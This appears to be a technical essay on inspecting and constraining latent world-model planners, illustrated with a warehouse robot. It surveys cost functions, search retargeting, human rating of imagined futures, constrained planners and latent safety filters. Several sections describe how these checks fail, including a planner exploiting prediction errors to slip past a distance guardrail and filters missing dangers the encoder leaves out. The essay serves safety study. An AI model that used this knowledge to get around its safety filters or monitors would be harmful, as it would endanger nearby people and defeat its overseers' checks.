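Extracting a model from the policy could still help an inspector examine an agent that has an explicit dynamics model. If the extracted model gives a 3% chance of contact in the short aisle and the dynamics model gives 0%, the policy probably relies on something other than the rollouts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider offer this as one explanation for high reward despite poor rollouts.

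### What a logged search tree proves

If engineers rerun a logged search and get the same visit counts and action, they have shown that the search ran as recorded. If the log includes the prior, they can also see whether the search selected a different action from the one the prior ranked highest.

The tree doesn't show where the prior came from. A strong preference for turning could come from a simple habit, from what the network learned over thousands of earlier searches, or from a plan it formed internally just before the search began. An inspector would need experiments like those on Sokoban and Leela to tell these apart.

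Planning could also take place inside a single node, where the log would record only the output. Hamrick and colleagues' Sokoban agent used a DRC network as its dynamics model, and other researchers have found plans in networks of this type. Theirs ran its layers once per step instead of three times, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also reports evidence of planning in DRC agents that run them once. Nobody has shown that the network plans when it is used to predict the next state.

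An operator who offers a search tree to explain an action should therefore also supply the edited searches. For the junction, these should include at least one search in which the short aisle is safe and one in which the long aisle is dangerous, with the visit counts for each.

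## Checking what the plan is scored on and stopping it before it is carried out

A robot can simulate the future correctly, choose its action based on that simulation, and still drive past a person at full speed if its score doesn't include that person's safety. An inspector therefore has to find out what the score includes. If something is missing, engineers can correct the score or add a check that can stop a plan before it reaches the motors.

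### Four places to look for the objective

| Where the objective sits | Planners that use it | How to inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor | MuZero, Dreamer, TD-MPC2 | Compare its output with the designers' reward on recorded steps |
| Learned value | MuZero, Dreamer, TD-MPC2 | Compare it with the total reward of many complete runs |
| Goal image | V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWorldModel | Look at it, then measure latent distances between photographs that differ in one respect |
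| Hand-written cost | Any planner to which engineers add one | Read the formula, then test the learned quantities that go into it |

A reward predictor is trained to reproduce the scores given by a rule that someone wrote down. The inspector can read the rule, have engineers drive the robot into a dummy, and check whether the network predicts the reward of −100. The network may predict poorly even if the rule is sound, especially for events that are rare in the recordings.

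The learned value is the hardest to interpret because it adds up everything that might still happen. Halfway down the short aisle, the value is 6.5, made up of +10 for the delivery, −0.5 for time and −3.0 for the 3% chance of contact. A robot with 35 seconds of empty aisle ahead also has a value of 6.5, so engineers can't tell from the value alone whether there is a risk of contact. The value also depends on the robot's later behaviour, so it changes whenever the policy does, even if the reward rule stays the same. To check the value when there is a 3% chance of losing 100 points, engineers need about 1,100 complete runs to estimate the average total to within one point (with 95% confidence).

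Engineers can make the value more readable by training separate value networks for delivery, time and contact. The three outputs would still add up to 6.5, but the inspector would see the −3.0.

### LeCun's case for stated costs

LeCun wants future AI systems to act only on costs that people have stated. In "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022), he sketches an agent with separate modules for perception, prediction, memory and cost, an actor that searches for good action sequences, and a configurator that prepares the other modules for a task. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the cost module computes a single number, the agent's predicted "discomfort". One part of the module, the *intrinsic cost*, is hard-wired so that training can't alter it, and covers such things as damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded rules.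 The other part is a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost, much as a value network predicts future reward.

In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) calls this design "objective-driven AI". Some of its objective functions describe the task, and others are fixed guardrails. LeCun argues that such an agent is controllable by construction, because every action results from minimizing functions that its designers chose.

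This holds only if the search determines the action. If engineers save time by training a policy to imitate the search, a new guardrail has no effect on the policy until they retrain it. The critic is also a learned value, so interpreting it has the same problems as interpreting any other learned value.

Steven Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that the design could lead to a controllable and even kind AI, but only if someone solves the hard problem of what to put in the intrinsic cost, which he compares to innate human drives such as the aversion to pain. LeCun provides a place for the costs that would make the agent safe but doesn't specify them. The list of costs grows quickly, because a warehouse robot penalized for touching people can still harm them by blocking a fire exit or leaving a parcel where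 someone will trip over it.

One reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture that might meet the objection, and so concedes that the original design doesn't. LeCun regards AI safety as an engineering problem like aviation safety, where designers test a system and correct its faults. That seems reasonable for a warehouse robot, because near misses would show engineers what they had left out of the cost function, but it is much less reassuring for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

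### How a bad prediction defeats a guardrail

Even a well-chosen cost depends on what the agent predicts. In the earlier example of the forgotten contact penalty, the short aisle scores 9.0 and the long one 7.5 when a person is standing close to the shelves. Engineers now subtract a penalty for nearness:

4 × max(0, 1.5 − d)

Here d is a probe's estimate of the smallest distance, in metres, between the robot and the person during the imagined rollout. In reality, the robot would pass 0.5 m from her.

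| Scoring of the short aisle | Penalty | Score | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 9.0 | Short aisle |
| Penalty, predicted distance 0.5 m (correct) | 4.0 | 5.0 | Long aisle |
| Penalty, predicted distance 1.2 m (wrong) | 1.2 | 7.8 | Short aisle |

The choice flips at a predicted distance of 1.125 m, so the probe has to be wrong by about 63 cm. Its errors have a standard deviation of 20 cm, which makes an error that large unlikely for any one plan. But if the planner compares 1,000 ways of driving past her at 0.5 m, and the errors are independent, the largest overestimate will be about 3.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 m. The plan with that error seems to pass her at 1.14 m and scores 7.56, just enough to win, so model exploitation can defeat a guardrail as easily as it can inflate a reward.

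With the penalty multiplied by five, the planner's choice flips at a predicted distance of 1.425 m, but the penalty is still zero at 1.5 m or more, whatever its weight. If the encoder doesn't represent the person at all, increasing the weight won't protect her. Engineers could instead start the penalty at 2.5 m, which allows for larger errors in the predicted distance but also keeps the robot away from people who are in no danger.

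### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that good enough interpretability tools would let engineers replace an AI's objective directly. If a trained system contains a search process, some part of the system must represent the search's target. Engineers could find that representation and replace it with the system's own concept of the goal they want. Wentworth calls this *retargeting the search*. He assumes that the search is general enough to work with a new target and that the system has a suitable concept to use as that target.

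Latent planners make the first assumption much easier to satisfy because their designers wrote the search as ordinary code. In V-JEPA 2-AC, the target is a photograph, which anyone can swap without interpretability tools. MuZero is harder to retarget because the old objective also shaped its values and priors. Suppose engineers add the forgotten contact penalty to the reward predictor and change no other network. Searching one action ahead gives the short aisle a score of −0.5 + 9.5 = 9.0, because the danger is in the second half and the old value estimate doesn't include it. With a two-action search, the score drops to −0.5 − 3.5 + 10 = 6.0, so the robot turns.

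Even a deep search starts from options that the old prior makes likely. Critics of Wentworth's proposal raise the same problem for AI in general. They argue that when a system picks the best of 10 plans, or of a million, the result may depend mostly on how it generated those plans, which a new target doesn't change.

The target may also be hard to find in a network that learned to search. The Sokoban agent prefers short paths, but researchers found no stored step penalty that an engineer could edit. Critics add that retargeting needs interpretability tools good enough to find both the search and the right concept, while weaker tools can still help overseers notice a suspicious plan.

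The second assumption is doubtful for a warehouse robot, which may represent how far away a person is without representing whether she is in danger. Even if a system has the right concept, someone still has to decide which concept that is, so retargeting doesn't answer Byrnes's objection.

### Asking people to rate imagined futures

If nobody can write the objective down, people may still recognize a bad outcome when they see one. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, a method that asks for judgements on behaviour the agent has only imagined:

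1. Engineers train a world model on recordings, for example of random actions.
2. The method generates imagined trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. Several networks learn to predict the labels. Their average prediction, combined with a fixed reward for each label, becomes the reward predictor.
4. The method generates new trajectories using the improved predictor. When the person is satisfied with what it has learned, a planner uses it to choose actions.

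ReQueST searches for four kinds of trajectory: those on which the networks' predictions differ most, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything already labelled. The high-reward trajectories are especially useful to an inspector because they show which behaviour the predictor wrongly scores highly. If the designers forgot the contact penalty, one of these trajectories might show the robot driving past the person at full speed. A rater could label it unsafe before the robot moved.

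Something similar happened in a simple navigation task, where the agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. The first examples contained neutral states near the starting corner and good states at the goal, so the predictor gave even higher scores to states further in the same direction. The imagined states it scored highest were in the far corner, beyond the goal, until the rater labelled them neutral.

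In the test, the agent started near the trap instead of in the opposite corner. The ReQueST predictor classified every unsafe state correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on labels for real trajectories hadn't learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time.

This was an easy test. A program stood in for the human rater, each imagined trajectory was only one step long, and Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand. When the agent was tested under the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives. Their car-racing experiment was harder, with camera images, a learned world model and 50-step trajectories. ReQueST again beat the methods that used only real trajectories. Leaving out the low-reward trajectories reduced its performance the most, because unsafe states were otherwise rare in the training data.

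Rahtz, Varma and colleagues later used ReQueST with human contractors on a 3D object-collection task (*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, 2022). They trained the world model on safe human trajectories and reported about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as with standard reinforcement learning.

The tradeoff between safety and progress depends on the reward values assigned to the labels, which the raters don't choose. In the navigation task, a good step was worth +1 and an unsafe one −10, so a step that the predictor considered 90% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe had a reward of −0.1. In car racing, the values were +10 and −1, so the same probabilities would give +8.9. An inspector should ask for these values as well as the labels, and check what the raters saw, since they can't object to a danger that the decoder leaves out.

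### Limiting the cost of imagined plans

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. Suppose a rush order triples the deduction for time to 0.3 points per second, and a plan again loses 100 points for contact. The short aisle then scores 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 and the long one 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so the robot takes the short aisle despite a 3% chance of hitting someone. If engineers instead prohibit any plan with more than a 1% chance of contact, the robot takes the long aisle however urgent the order is.

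*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of limit to DreamerV3. It adds one network that predicts the cost of each step and another that estimates future cost, so the safety estimates can be read separately from reward. The agent tries to maximize reward while keeping its expected cost within a limit. One version searches before every action, much as TD-MPC2 does, but ranks the imagined rollouts differently. It adds up the predicted costs of each rollout and scales the sum to the length of a whole episode. If enough rollouts stay below the limit, it ranks only those, by reward. Otherwise it ranks all of them by cost, lowest first.

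Huang and colleagues scale up the predicted cost of a short rollout to the length of the episode to avoid errors in the learned estimate of future cost, but this can overstate or miss danger. For example, if one step of a 15-step rollout has a predicted cost of 0.03 and the others have none, the estimate for a 1,000-step episode, ignoring discounting, is 0.03 ÷ 15 × 1,000 = 2.0. This treats the robot as if it met the same danger every 15 steps. If the danger came at step 16 instead, the estimate would be zero because the rollout would end before reaching it.

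The limit can also fail to keep the robot out of danger. If there are people in both aisles and too few candidates meet the limit, the least dangerous ones rank highest, and the robot may still carry out a plan that exceeds the limit. Engineers who want the robot to stop in such cases have to add a rule for that.

Two other versions subtract a weighted cost, and the weight rises when the agent exceeds its limit. One uses the weighted cost during the search, and the other uses it only to train a policy in 15-step imagined rollouts. On five simulated navigation tasks with camera images, the trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent with a world model, at 94.3% lower cost. The search-based version earned more reward than the trained policy on a task with moving obstacles, but the trained policy was better at learning to push a box.

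An inspector has to ask which version a robot uses, because the trained policy doesn't check any plan when it acts. She should also ask where the cost comes from. The simulator supplied it in these experiments, but in a warehouse someone would have to define and measure it.

### A safety filter in latent space

A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and replaces it if necessary. It can be separate from the planner, so it can protect people even when the planner has the wrong objective. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build one from a world model:

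1. Engineers train the world model on recordings that include some failures.
2. They label observations as safe or failed and train a classifier, ℓ, that is negative for latent states where a failure has occurred.
3. Using imagined rollouts, they train a safety value, V, and a fallback policy that tries to keep the value as high as possible.
4. When a planner or a person proposes an action, the filter imagines the next state. If V is above a small threshold there, the action goes ahead. If not, the fallback policy takes over.

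Leaving out discounting and randomness, the safety value satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

where z′ is the state that follows action a. *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains V as the worst point on the path that the safest possible policy would take. Suppose ℓ is the robot's distance from a person, and the robot is 0.8 m away but moving fast. If it brakes as hard as it can, the distance is 0.3 m after one step and −0.2 m, meaning contact, after two. V is the lowest of these numbers, −0.2, so the filter knows that it is already too late to stop. It should have acted while V was still positive. An ordinary value adds up rewards, so a fast delivery can make up for a collision, but a minimum can't be improved by anything that happens later.

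In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one recording, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Across 50 trials, the filter reduced the rate of trials with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised the rate of successful lifts from 64% to 80%.

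Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. Over 15 trials, a deliberately poor policy spilled sweets 73.4% of the time by itself and 26.4% of the time with the filter. Three of the four remaining spills involved a single sweet. The filter also worked with differently coloured Skittles bags, but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. The researchers suspect that the world model couldn't predict how the stiffer bags would move.

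The researchers could compare the safety value with an exact solution only in a toy driving task. In that task, the fallback policy avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting points where avoiding one was possible, compared with 246 for a policy given the car's true state. The robot arm task has no exact solution to compare with, and the researchers say that their implementation has no formal guarantee. The filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, and engineers have to retrain it for every new kind of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses the need for retraining by letting a user specify what to avoid with an image while the robot is running. An inspector should check which situations the filter treats as similar to that image.

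### When the filter misses the danger

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of a safety filter misled by its world model. A simulated car has to avoid two regions, but the training data contain no examples of it entering one of the two. In imagined rollouts where the car drives into that region, it suddenly reappears in a safe place, so the filter does not intervene.

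Their filter treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It measures the disagreement u within an ensemble that predicts the next latent state, and replaces ℓ with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. When u exceeds the threshold ε, the result is negative even if the imagined state looks safe. The measure of disagreement separates a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness, so a coin toss that all the networks predict correctly doesn't count as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues report that the filter anticipated hazards and proposed safe actions in simulation and on a real robot arm.

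They set ε using recordings held back from training, so that the filter accepts a chosen share of familiar transitions. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect a given share of unfamiliar dangers.

The filter can't react to a person the encoder has left out of the latent state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball towards a goal. A block in the ball's way appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. The researchers compared three filters: one that uses the planner's own latent state, one that uses a latent state also trained to predict safety, and one with its own encoder trained only on safety labels. When a filter rejects an action, the ball brakes.

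They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. They took one unsafe action from each of 598 recordings, ranked the actions by the filter's danger score, and put the threshold at the 11th lowest score, so that the filter would accept only the ten actions below it.

| Filter | Unsafe actions due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact with wall / block |
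|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 37% / 11% |
| On the planner's latent state | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% | 1% / 3% |
| On a latent state also trained on safety | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% | 0% / 1% |
| With a separate safety encoder | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% | 6% / 1% |

To find out why, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the filter with a separate encoder distinguished them in 86% of pairs. The evidence for this advantage comes from only one maze and one world model, and the filter with a separate encoder let the ball hit walls more often than the other filters did. Still, the experiment is a good reason for engineers to try a separate encoder for the warehouse robot, and the scene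 pairs are easy to reproduce with a dummy.

A filter with a low overall error rate can still miss a large share of one kind of hazard. Suppose 950 of the warehouse robot's 1,000 recorded hazards involve shelves and 50 involve people. A filter that accepts 2% of the hazards misses 20, and if all 20 involve people, it misses 40% of the hazards to people.

The 2% figure also applies only if the hazards the robot meets in use resemble those in the recordings. Mootz and colleagues recorded random actions, whereas a planner searches for actions that score well and may find those the filter wrongly accepts. An inspector should therefore ask for the error rate on actions that the robot's own planner proposes, with separate figures for people, shelves and vehicles.

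## Ways of joining a latent planner to a language model

A latent planner scores futures with rewards, costs or distances, so it can't use an instruction such as "take this to bay 4 and keep away from people" until another component translates it. Engineers can use a language model for this, often a *vision-language model*, which accepts images as well as text. Depending on the design, the language model supplies the goal, judges the imagined futures, or shares a network with the part that predicts them.

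The combined system uses or produces some text, but an inspector can't assume that the text contains the plan. The designs differ in what passes through text and in which component chooses the action:

| Design | In words | Only in vectors | Has the last say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction starts the search | The instruction | The predicted states and the encoded goal image | The latent planner |
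| Instruction scores the futures | The goal | The predicted states and the encoded goal | The latent planner |
| Language model ranks described futures | The task, a description of each future and the choice | The predicted states behind the descriptions | The language model, from a short list |
| World action model | The instruction | The predicted future | The network that generates the actions |
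| Question-answering world model | Questions about the future and their answers | The computation behind the answers | The planner that uses the answers |

### An instruction that guides the search

Chahe and Zhou (2026), in *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation*, present PiJEPA, a navigation system that receives a camera image, a photograph of the goal and an instruction such as "move towards the stairs". A small language model called T5 encodes the instruction as vectors and writes nothing itself. The system then chooses its actions in four steps:

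1. Octo, the imitation-trained policy that V-JEPA 2-AC was compared with, proposes four action sequences that suit the image and the instruction.
2. The planner uses the mean and spread of these four as the starting point for its search.
3. In each of four rounds, it draws 32 candidate sequences, runs them through a JEPA world model and measures how far each imagined outcome is from the encoded goal photograph. It then moves the mean towards the best four.
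4. It draws one of the last round's best four at random, favouring those that end nearest the goal.

With eight actions per sequence, one decision involves 4 × 32 × 8 = 1,024 imagined states, few enough to log in full. The log should also include the random draw, because the planner chooses randomly among the last four candidates, weighting each by exp(0.8 × (c_min − c)), where c is the candidate's distance score and c_min is the lowest of the four. If the scores are 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.0, the probabilities are 43%, 29%, 19% and 9%, so more than half the time the planner chooses a candidate other than the best one.

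The instruction affects only Octo's proposal. If someone tells the warehouse robot to keep away from people, Octo may propose a detour, but the score measures only the distance to the photograph, so the search can move the route back towards them. The planner limits how far the route can move in one round by capping the standard deviation at 0.05, for actions that range from −1 to 1. Octo therefore has more influence over the route than the planner's control of the final choice suggests. An inspector can measure this influence by comparing Octo's proposals with the final plan.

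Chahe and Zhou tested the system on recordings and measured how far each predicted path was from the one in the recording. These are the root-mean-square position errors with two different image encoders:

| Method | DINOv2 encoder | V-JEPA 2 encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Octo alone | 1.98 m | 1.72 m |
| Search without Octo's proposals | 1.85 m | 1.87 m |
| Best of Octo's four proposals according to the world model | 1.80 m | 1.67 m |
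| PiJEPA | 1.78 m | 1.65 m |

The PiJEPA paper claims that its method significantly outperforms both Octo and the unaided search, which seems too strong for differences of 7 to 22 cm reported without margins of error. Most of the gain over Octo came from using the world model to choose among Octo's proposals, and the search contributed only 2 cm. The unaided search was also confined to small steps around the middle of the action range, which may explain part of its error. The measure is distance from a recorded path, so a different route that follows the instruction equally well counts as a mistake.

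In one failure, Octo was told to "Follow the building" when several buildings were in view, and it headed for the wrong one. The world model couldn't correct this, because its predicted states stayed almost the same whatever actions the planner tried. An inspector who read only the instruction would have noticed the ambiguity but not the problem with the world model's predictions.

*Grounded World Model* (2026) scores imagined futures by how closely they match the written instruction. Its world model predicts future states in the latent space of a model that already relates video to text. A fixed readout converts both the imagined future and the written goal into vectors of length 1, and the planner searches for actions that maximize the cosine similarity between them. For vectors of length 1, this is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. If the goal is (1, 0) and two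 futures are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the planner ranks the first future higher.

With this design, the inspector can read the goal as a sentence, but she doesn't know how much each part affects the robot's choices. A future in which the robot delivers the parcel after brushing past a worker might match "the parcel is at bay 4 and nobody was disturbed" better than one in which it is still taking the long way round. She can test this by deleting "and nobody was disturbed" from the goal. If the ranking of the futures never changes, those words have no effect.

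### FOREWARN: a language model that ranks imagined futures

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, give the final choice to a vision-language model. Their robot arm has a policy that learned from demonstrations and knows several ways to do each task. It can pick up a cup by the handle or by the rim with a finger inside, for example, and only the first is acceptable when serving water to a guest. The policy doesn't reliably choose the right one, so their system, FOREWARN, chooses for it:

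1. The policy proposes 100 plans of 64 actions each, or about four seconds of movement. FOREWARN groups them into six.
2. A DreamerV3 world model predicts what would follow from each of the six plans. FOREWARN keeps every fourth latent state, which leaves 16 per plan.
3. Llama 3.2, a vision-language model with 11 billion parameters, turns each set of 16 states into a sentence such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
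4. The same model receives the task description and the six sentences, and picks a plan for the robot to carry out.

Dreamer normally uses its world model only during training, but here the same kind of model is used to plan at decision time. This model has no reward predictor because the recordings contain no rewards. Only the task description defines what counts as a good outcome, and the language model determines how to apply it.

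The paper describes the first step in two different ways. In the main text, the system picks six representative plans, but in the appendix, it sorts the plans into six clusters and averages each cluster. An average can be a plan that the policy never proposed, which is also a risk in TD-MPC2's search. An inspector would need to check the code to find out which method the robot used.

#### Connecting latent states to the language model

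Llama normally receives an image as a series of vectors from its image encoder. Wu and colleagues removed that encoder and supplied the world model's predicted states instead. A single linear layer converts each latent state z into a vector e = Wz + b of the size that Llama takes as input, so one plan is passed to Llama as 16 vectors.

To train the connection, they ran the world model on the actions from each recording and wrote a sentence describing what the robot had actually done. They then adjusted the linear layer and a small set of added weights in Llama, 0.27% of the model's size, to make that sentence more probable. The world model stayed frozen. It had learned from 300 recordings per task, including failures and successes.

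The sentences describe the recordings rather than the imagined states, so if the world model always imagines the gripper slightly too low, Llama can learn to compensate and still describe the grasp correctly. A correct sentence is therefore weak evidence that the rollout was accurate.

Wu and colleagues compared FOREWARN's descriptions with those of several alternatives. The percentages are the share of descriptions that they judged to match what happened:

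| What the language model received | Language model | Cup | Bag of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted latent states (FOREWARN) | Fine-tuned Llama | 87% | 75% |
| Latent states encoded from the real outcome | Fine-tuned Llama | 92% | 77% |
| Current image and planned actions, no world model | Fine-tuned Llama | 37% | 36% |
| Images decoded from the predicted states | GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 36% | 33% |
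| Real images of the outcome | GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 61% | 43% |

FOREWARN scored only 2 to 5 points lower with predicted outcomes than with real ones, but 39 to 50 points lower without the world model. The language model evidently could not work out the consequences of a list of gripper positions by itself.

The result for decoded images is harder to interpret. GPT-4o had no training on this task and did badly even with real images, so its low score doesn't show that the decoded images lacked the necessary information. A fairer test would fine-tune the same model on the decoded images. Until someone does that, the experiment doesn't settle whether a language model can judge a plan better from latent states than from pictures that a person could also check.

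#### Success on the robot

For the robot trials, Wu and colleagues added a third task, moving a fork into a bowl. They also changed each task description so that a different grasp became the right one. In the cup task, for instance, they described the handle as covered with oil.

| Method | Original description: cup / bag / fork | New description: cup / bag / fork |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30% / 20% / 10% | 50% / 40% / 30% |
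| FOREWARN | 80% / 70% / 70% | 80% / 70% / 60% |
| Language model without a world model | 40% / 20% / 20% | 30% / 50% / 20% |
| Language model picks directly from latent states | 80% / 40% / 50% | 30% / 40% / 30% |
| Success classifier on latent states | 80% / 70% / 70% | 0% / 10% / 20% |

Wu and colleagues report 20 trials per setting, but their margins of error are what 10 trials would give, and every success rate is a multiple of 10%. Differences of 10 or 20 points therefore mean little. The team didn't test decoded images on the robot.

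The classifier equalled FOREWARN on the original descriptions and almost always failed on the new ones. This is unsurprising, because it learned what success meant under the original description and never receives the text. The system in the fourth row is a better comparison. It has the same world model and language model as FOREWARN and does receive the description, but it picks a plan directly from the predicted states without first describing them in words. Its average fell from 57% to 33% with the new descriptions, while FOREWARN's fell from 73% to 70%. Describing the outcome in words first seems to have allowed the language model to apply an instruction that wasn't in its training.

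This intermediate step also helps an inspector. In the final step, the language model receives the six sentences without the latent states, so an outcome that no sentence mentions can't affect the choice. If the sentence for the short aisle is "the robot drives to the bay and delivers the parcel", the language model can't take the person in the aisle into account. The inspector can also edit a sentence and see whether the choice changes, which is much easier than editing a latent state.

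#### What the six sentences leave out

FOREWARN describes only one future per plan, the most likely one according to the world model. If the robot has a 3% chance of touching the person in the short aisle, the most likely future contains no contact, so the description will probably not mention any. A sample of 100 futures for each of the six plans would include some contacts. But FOREWARN takes 1.3 seconds to write six sentences, so describing all 600 futures would take over two minutes at the same rate.

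The whole decision already takes 3.7 seconds, including 0.1 seconds for the world model. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second could cover about 5 metres before the robot moves.

FOREWARN also assumes that at least one of the six plans is acceptable. Wu and colleagues leave detecting when none is acceptable to future work, but they did test the system as a monitor that judges a single plan before the robot carries it out. On 20 recordings per task, it detected 89% of failing plans with the original descriptions and 78% with the new ones. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the system's failures to imprecise predictions by the world model, which had little training data.

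### World action models

FOREWARN's components are separate, so an engineer can record what passes between them. Other systems connect language, prediction and action much more tightly. They start from either a video-generating model or a *vision-language-action model*, which is a vision-language model adapted to output robot movements. Systems that both generate actions and predict how the scene will change are called *world action models*.

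*Foresight Without Seeing* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these models by how they use predictions of the future to choose actions. Some generate future images and then infer actions from them, and some generate both together. Others predict the future only during training and act on features of the current image. An inspector could watch the imagined video in the first two kinds, but generating it is slow, so several systems from 2026 represent the predicted future as vectors instead.

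#### PLaW-VLA

*PLaW-VLA* (2026) describes a network with three parts that exchange information through a shared attention mechanism. The first encodes the camera images and the instruction. The second predicts several future latent states at once, in the latent space of a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder. The third generates the actions. As a product of probabilities, the design is

p(φ | o, c) × p(ẑ | o, φ) × p(a | φ, z, ẑ)

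where o stands for the observations, c is the instruction, φ is the encoded scene and instruction, z and ẑ are the past and predicted latent states, and a is the sequence of actions.

The actions appear only in the last factor. PLaW-VLA predicts how the scene will develop as the robot does its task, then generates actions to match. It doesn't predict what would follow from a particular action, so it lacks the dynamics model that MuZero and V-JEPA 2-AC have, and it doesn't compare alternatives. An inspector can't learn what the robot expected to happen in the other aisle, either from the log or by running the model with different actions.

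PLaW-VLA succeeded in 97.4% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, compared with 96.9% for π0.5, the policy it builds on. The difference was larger on the longest tasks in another benchmark, RoboTwin, where success in randomized scenes rose from 67.4% to 79.2%. On a two-armed wheeled robot, PLaW-VLA made more progress than π0.5 on all four tasks, which included folding a towel and packing a toy.

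One experiment tested whether the predicted future affects the actions. Masking all the predicted states in the trained system lowered success on LIBERO from 97.4% to 93.1%, so the actions depend on the predictions to some extent. But a version trained from the start without passing the predictions to the action generator scored 96.9%. Much of the drop from masking may therefore come from removing an input the network was trained with, rather than from losing useful information about the future.

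#### World Pilot and ForeWAM

*World Pilot* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) keeps the predictor separate from the vision-language model. A frozen world action model called Cosmos Policy produces a latent prediction of the future scene and a draft of the robot's movements. World Pilot adds the predicted scene to the vision-language model's internal vectors and compresses the draft into a single vector for the action generator, which produces the movements that the robot carries out.

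The scene is predicted from the draft, but the robot may do something else. If the draft route follows the long aisle and the action generator sends the robot down the short one, a picture decoded from the prediction will show an empty aisle that the robot never enters. Engineers should therefore log the draft alongside the executed movements. The inspector can treat the prediction as the robot's expected future only when the movements closely match the draft.

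Huang and colleagues' ForeWAM goes further in avoiding images. It uses a video-generating network that normally starts with random noise for each future frame and refines it over many passes. ForeWAM runs only one pass and gives the network's intermediate results to the action generator, so no finished prediction of the future exists while the robot is acting. Engineers could let the network complete the frames afterwards, but an inspector would then see the result of computation that had no part in the robot's choice.

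Skipping the video reduces the time per decision from 556 to 89 milliseconds compared with Fast-WAM, an earlier model that acts on features of the current image. In a matched comparison on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera position, lighting and other conditions of the LIBERO tasks, access to the unfinished future raised success from 53.6% to 58.5%. Success reached 76.7% when Huang and colleagues also trained the network to represent changes caused by the robot's actions. The future-related vectors were of limited use to the action generator until training shaped them for control, so their presence in a log is weak evidence of how much the robot relied on them.

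All three systems report results on LIBERO-Plus:

| System | What the action generator receives | Success overall | Success with a changed camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLaW-VLA | Predicted latent states | 72.7% | 41.5% |
| ForeWAM | Intermediate results for future frames | 77.6% | 61.7% |
| World Pilot | A predicted scene, through the vision-language model, and a draft of the movements | 84.7% | 82.8% |

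The systems build on different models with different training data, so the table doesn't show which way of passing on the predicted future is best. An inspector should ask for separate figures for each condition, because an overall rate can hide a weakness in one of them. PLaW-VLA, for example, failed more than half the time when the camera changed, and a knock could easily cause such a change in a warehouse robot.

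#### A readable label for each skill

A system can also express one small part of the decision in symbols. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026) describes a robot policy that first selects a skill from a fixed list. A JEPA predictor then forecasts the next latent state for that skill, and a third network turns the forecast into movements. An inspector can read the skill label directly, but not the forecast or the reasons for choosing the skill, and the label "drive to bay" would be the same for both aisles.

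There is still little evidence for this design. Lee trained the policy once per camera setup and tested it only in simulation, where it succeeded in 40.0% of 200 episodes with two cameras and 10.5% with one. Lee notes that other policies have scored higher on the same tasks.

### Asking about the future in words

*Semantic World Models* (2025) proposes a world model that takes the current image, a sequence of actions and a question about the future, and outputs an answer in words without generating an image of that future. For the warehouse robot, the question might be "Will the robot touch the person?", asked once with the actions for the short aisle and once with those for the long one.

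According to Zidan and colleagues, such a model can support planning by sampling candidate actions or by using gradients to improve a policy. In the simplest version, engineers turn the model's answers into a score. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 3% for the short aisle, they can multiply that by the penalty of 100 to get the same expected penalty of 3.0 as before. The inspector can then read the question and answer that led the robot to reject a route.

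She can also ask a new question, such as whether the robot will block the fire exit, without the labelled recordings that a new probe would need. But the model may be unreliable on kinds of question it wasn't trained on and, as with probes, she won't learn about a danger that nobody asks about. Because the model produces no imagined state, she has nothing to decode or to compare with a later camera image. To test accuracy, engineers instead drive the robot along each route with a dummy in various places and count how often the model correctly predicted contact.

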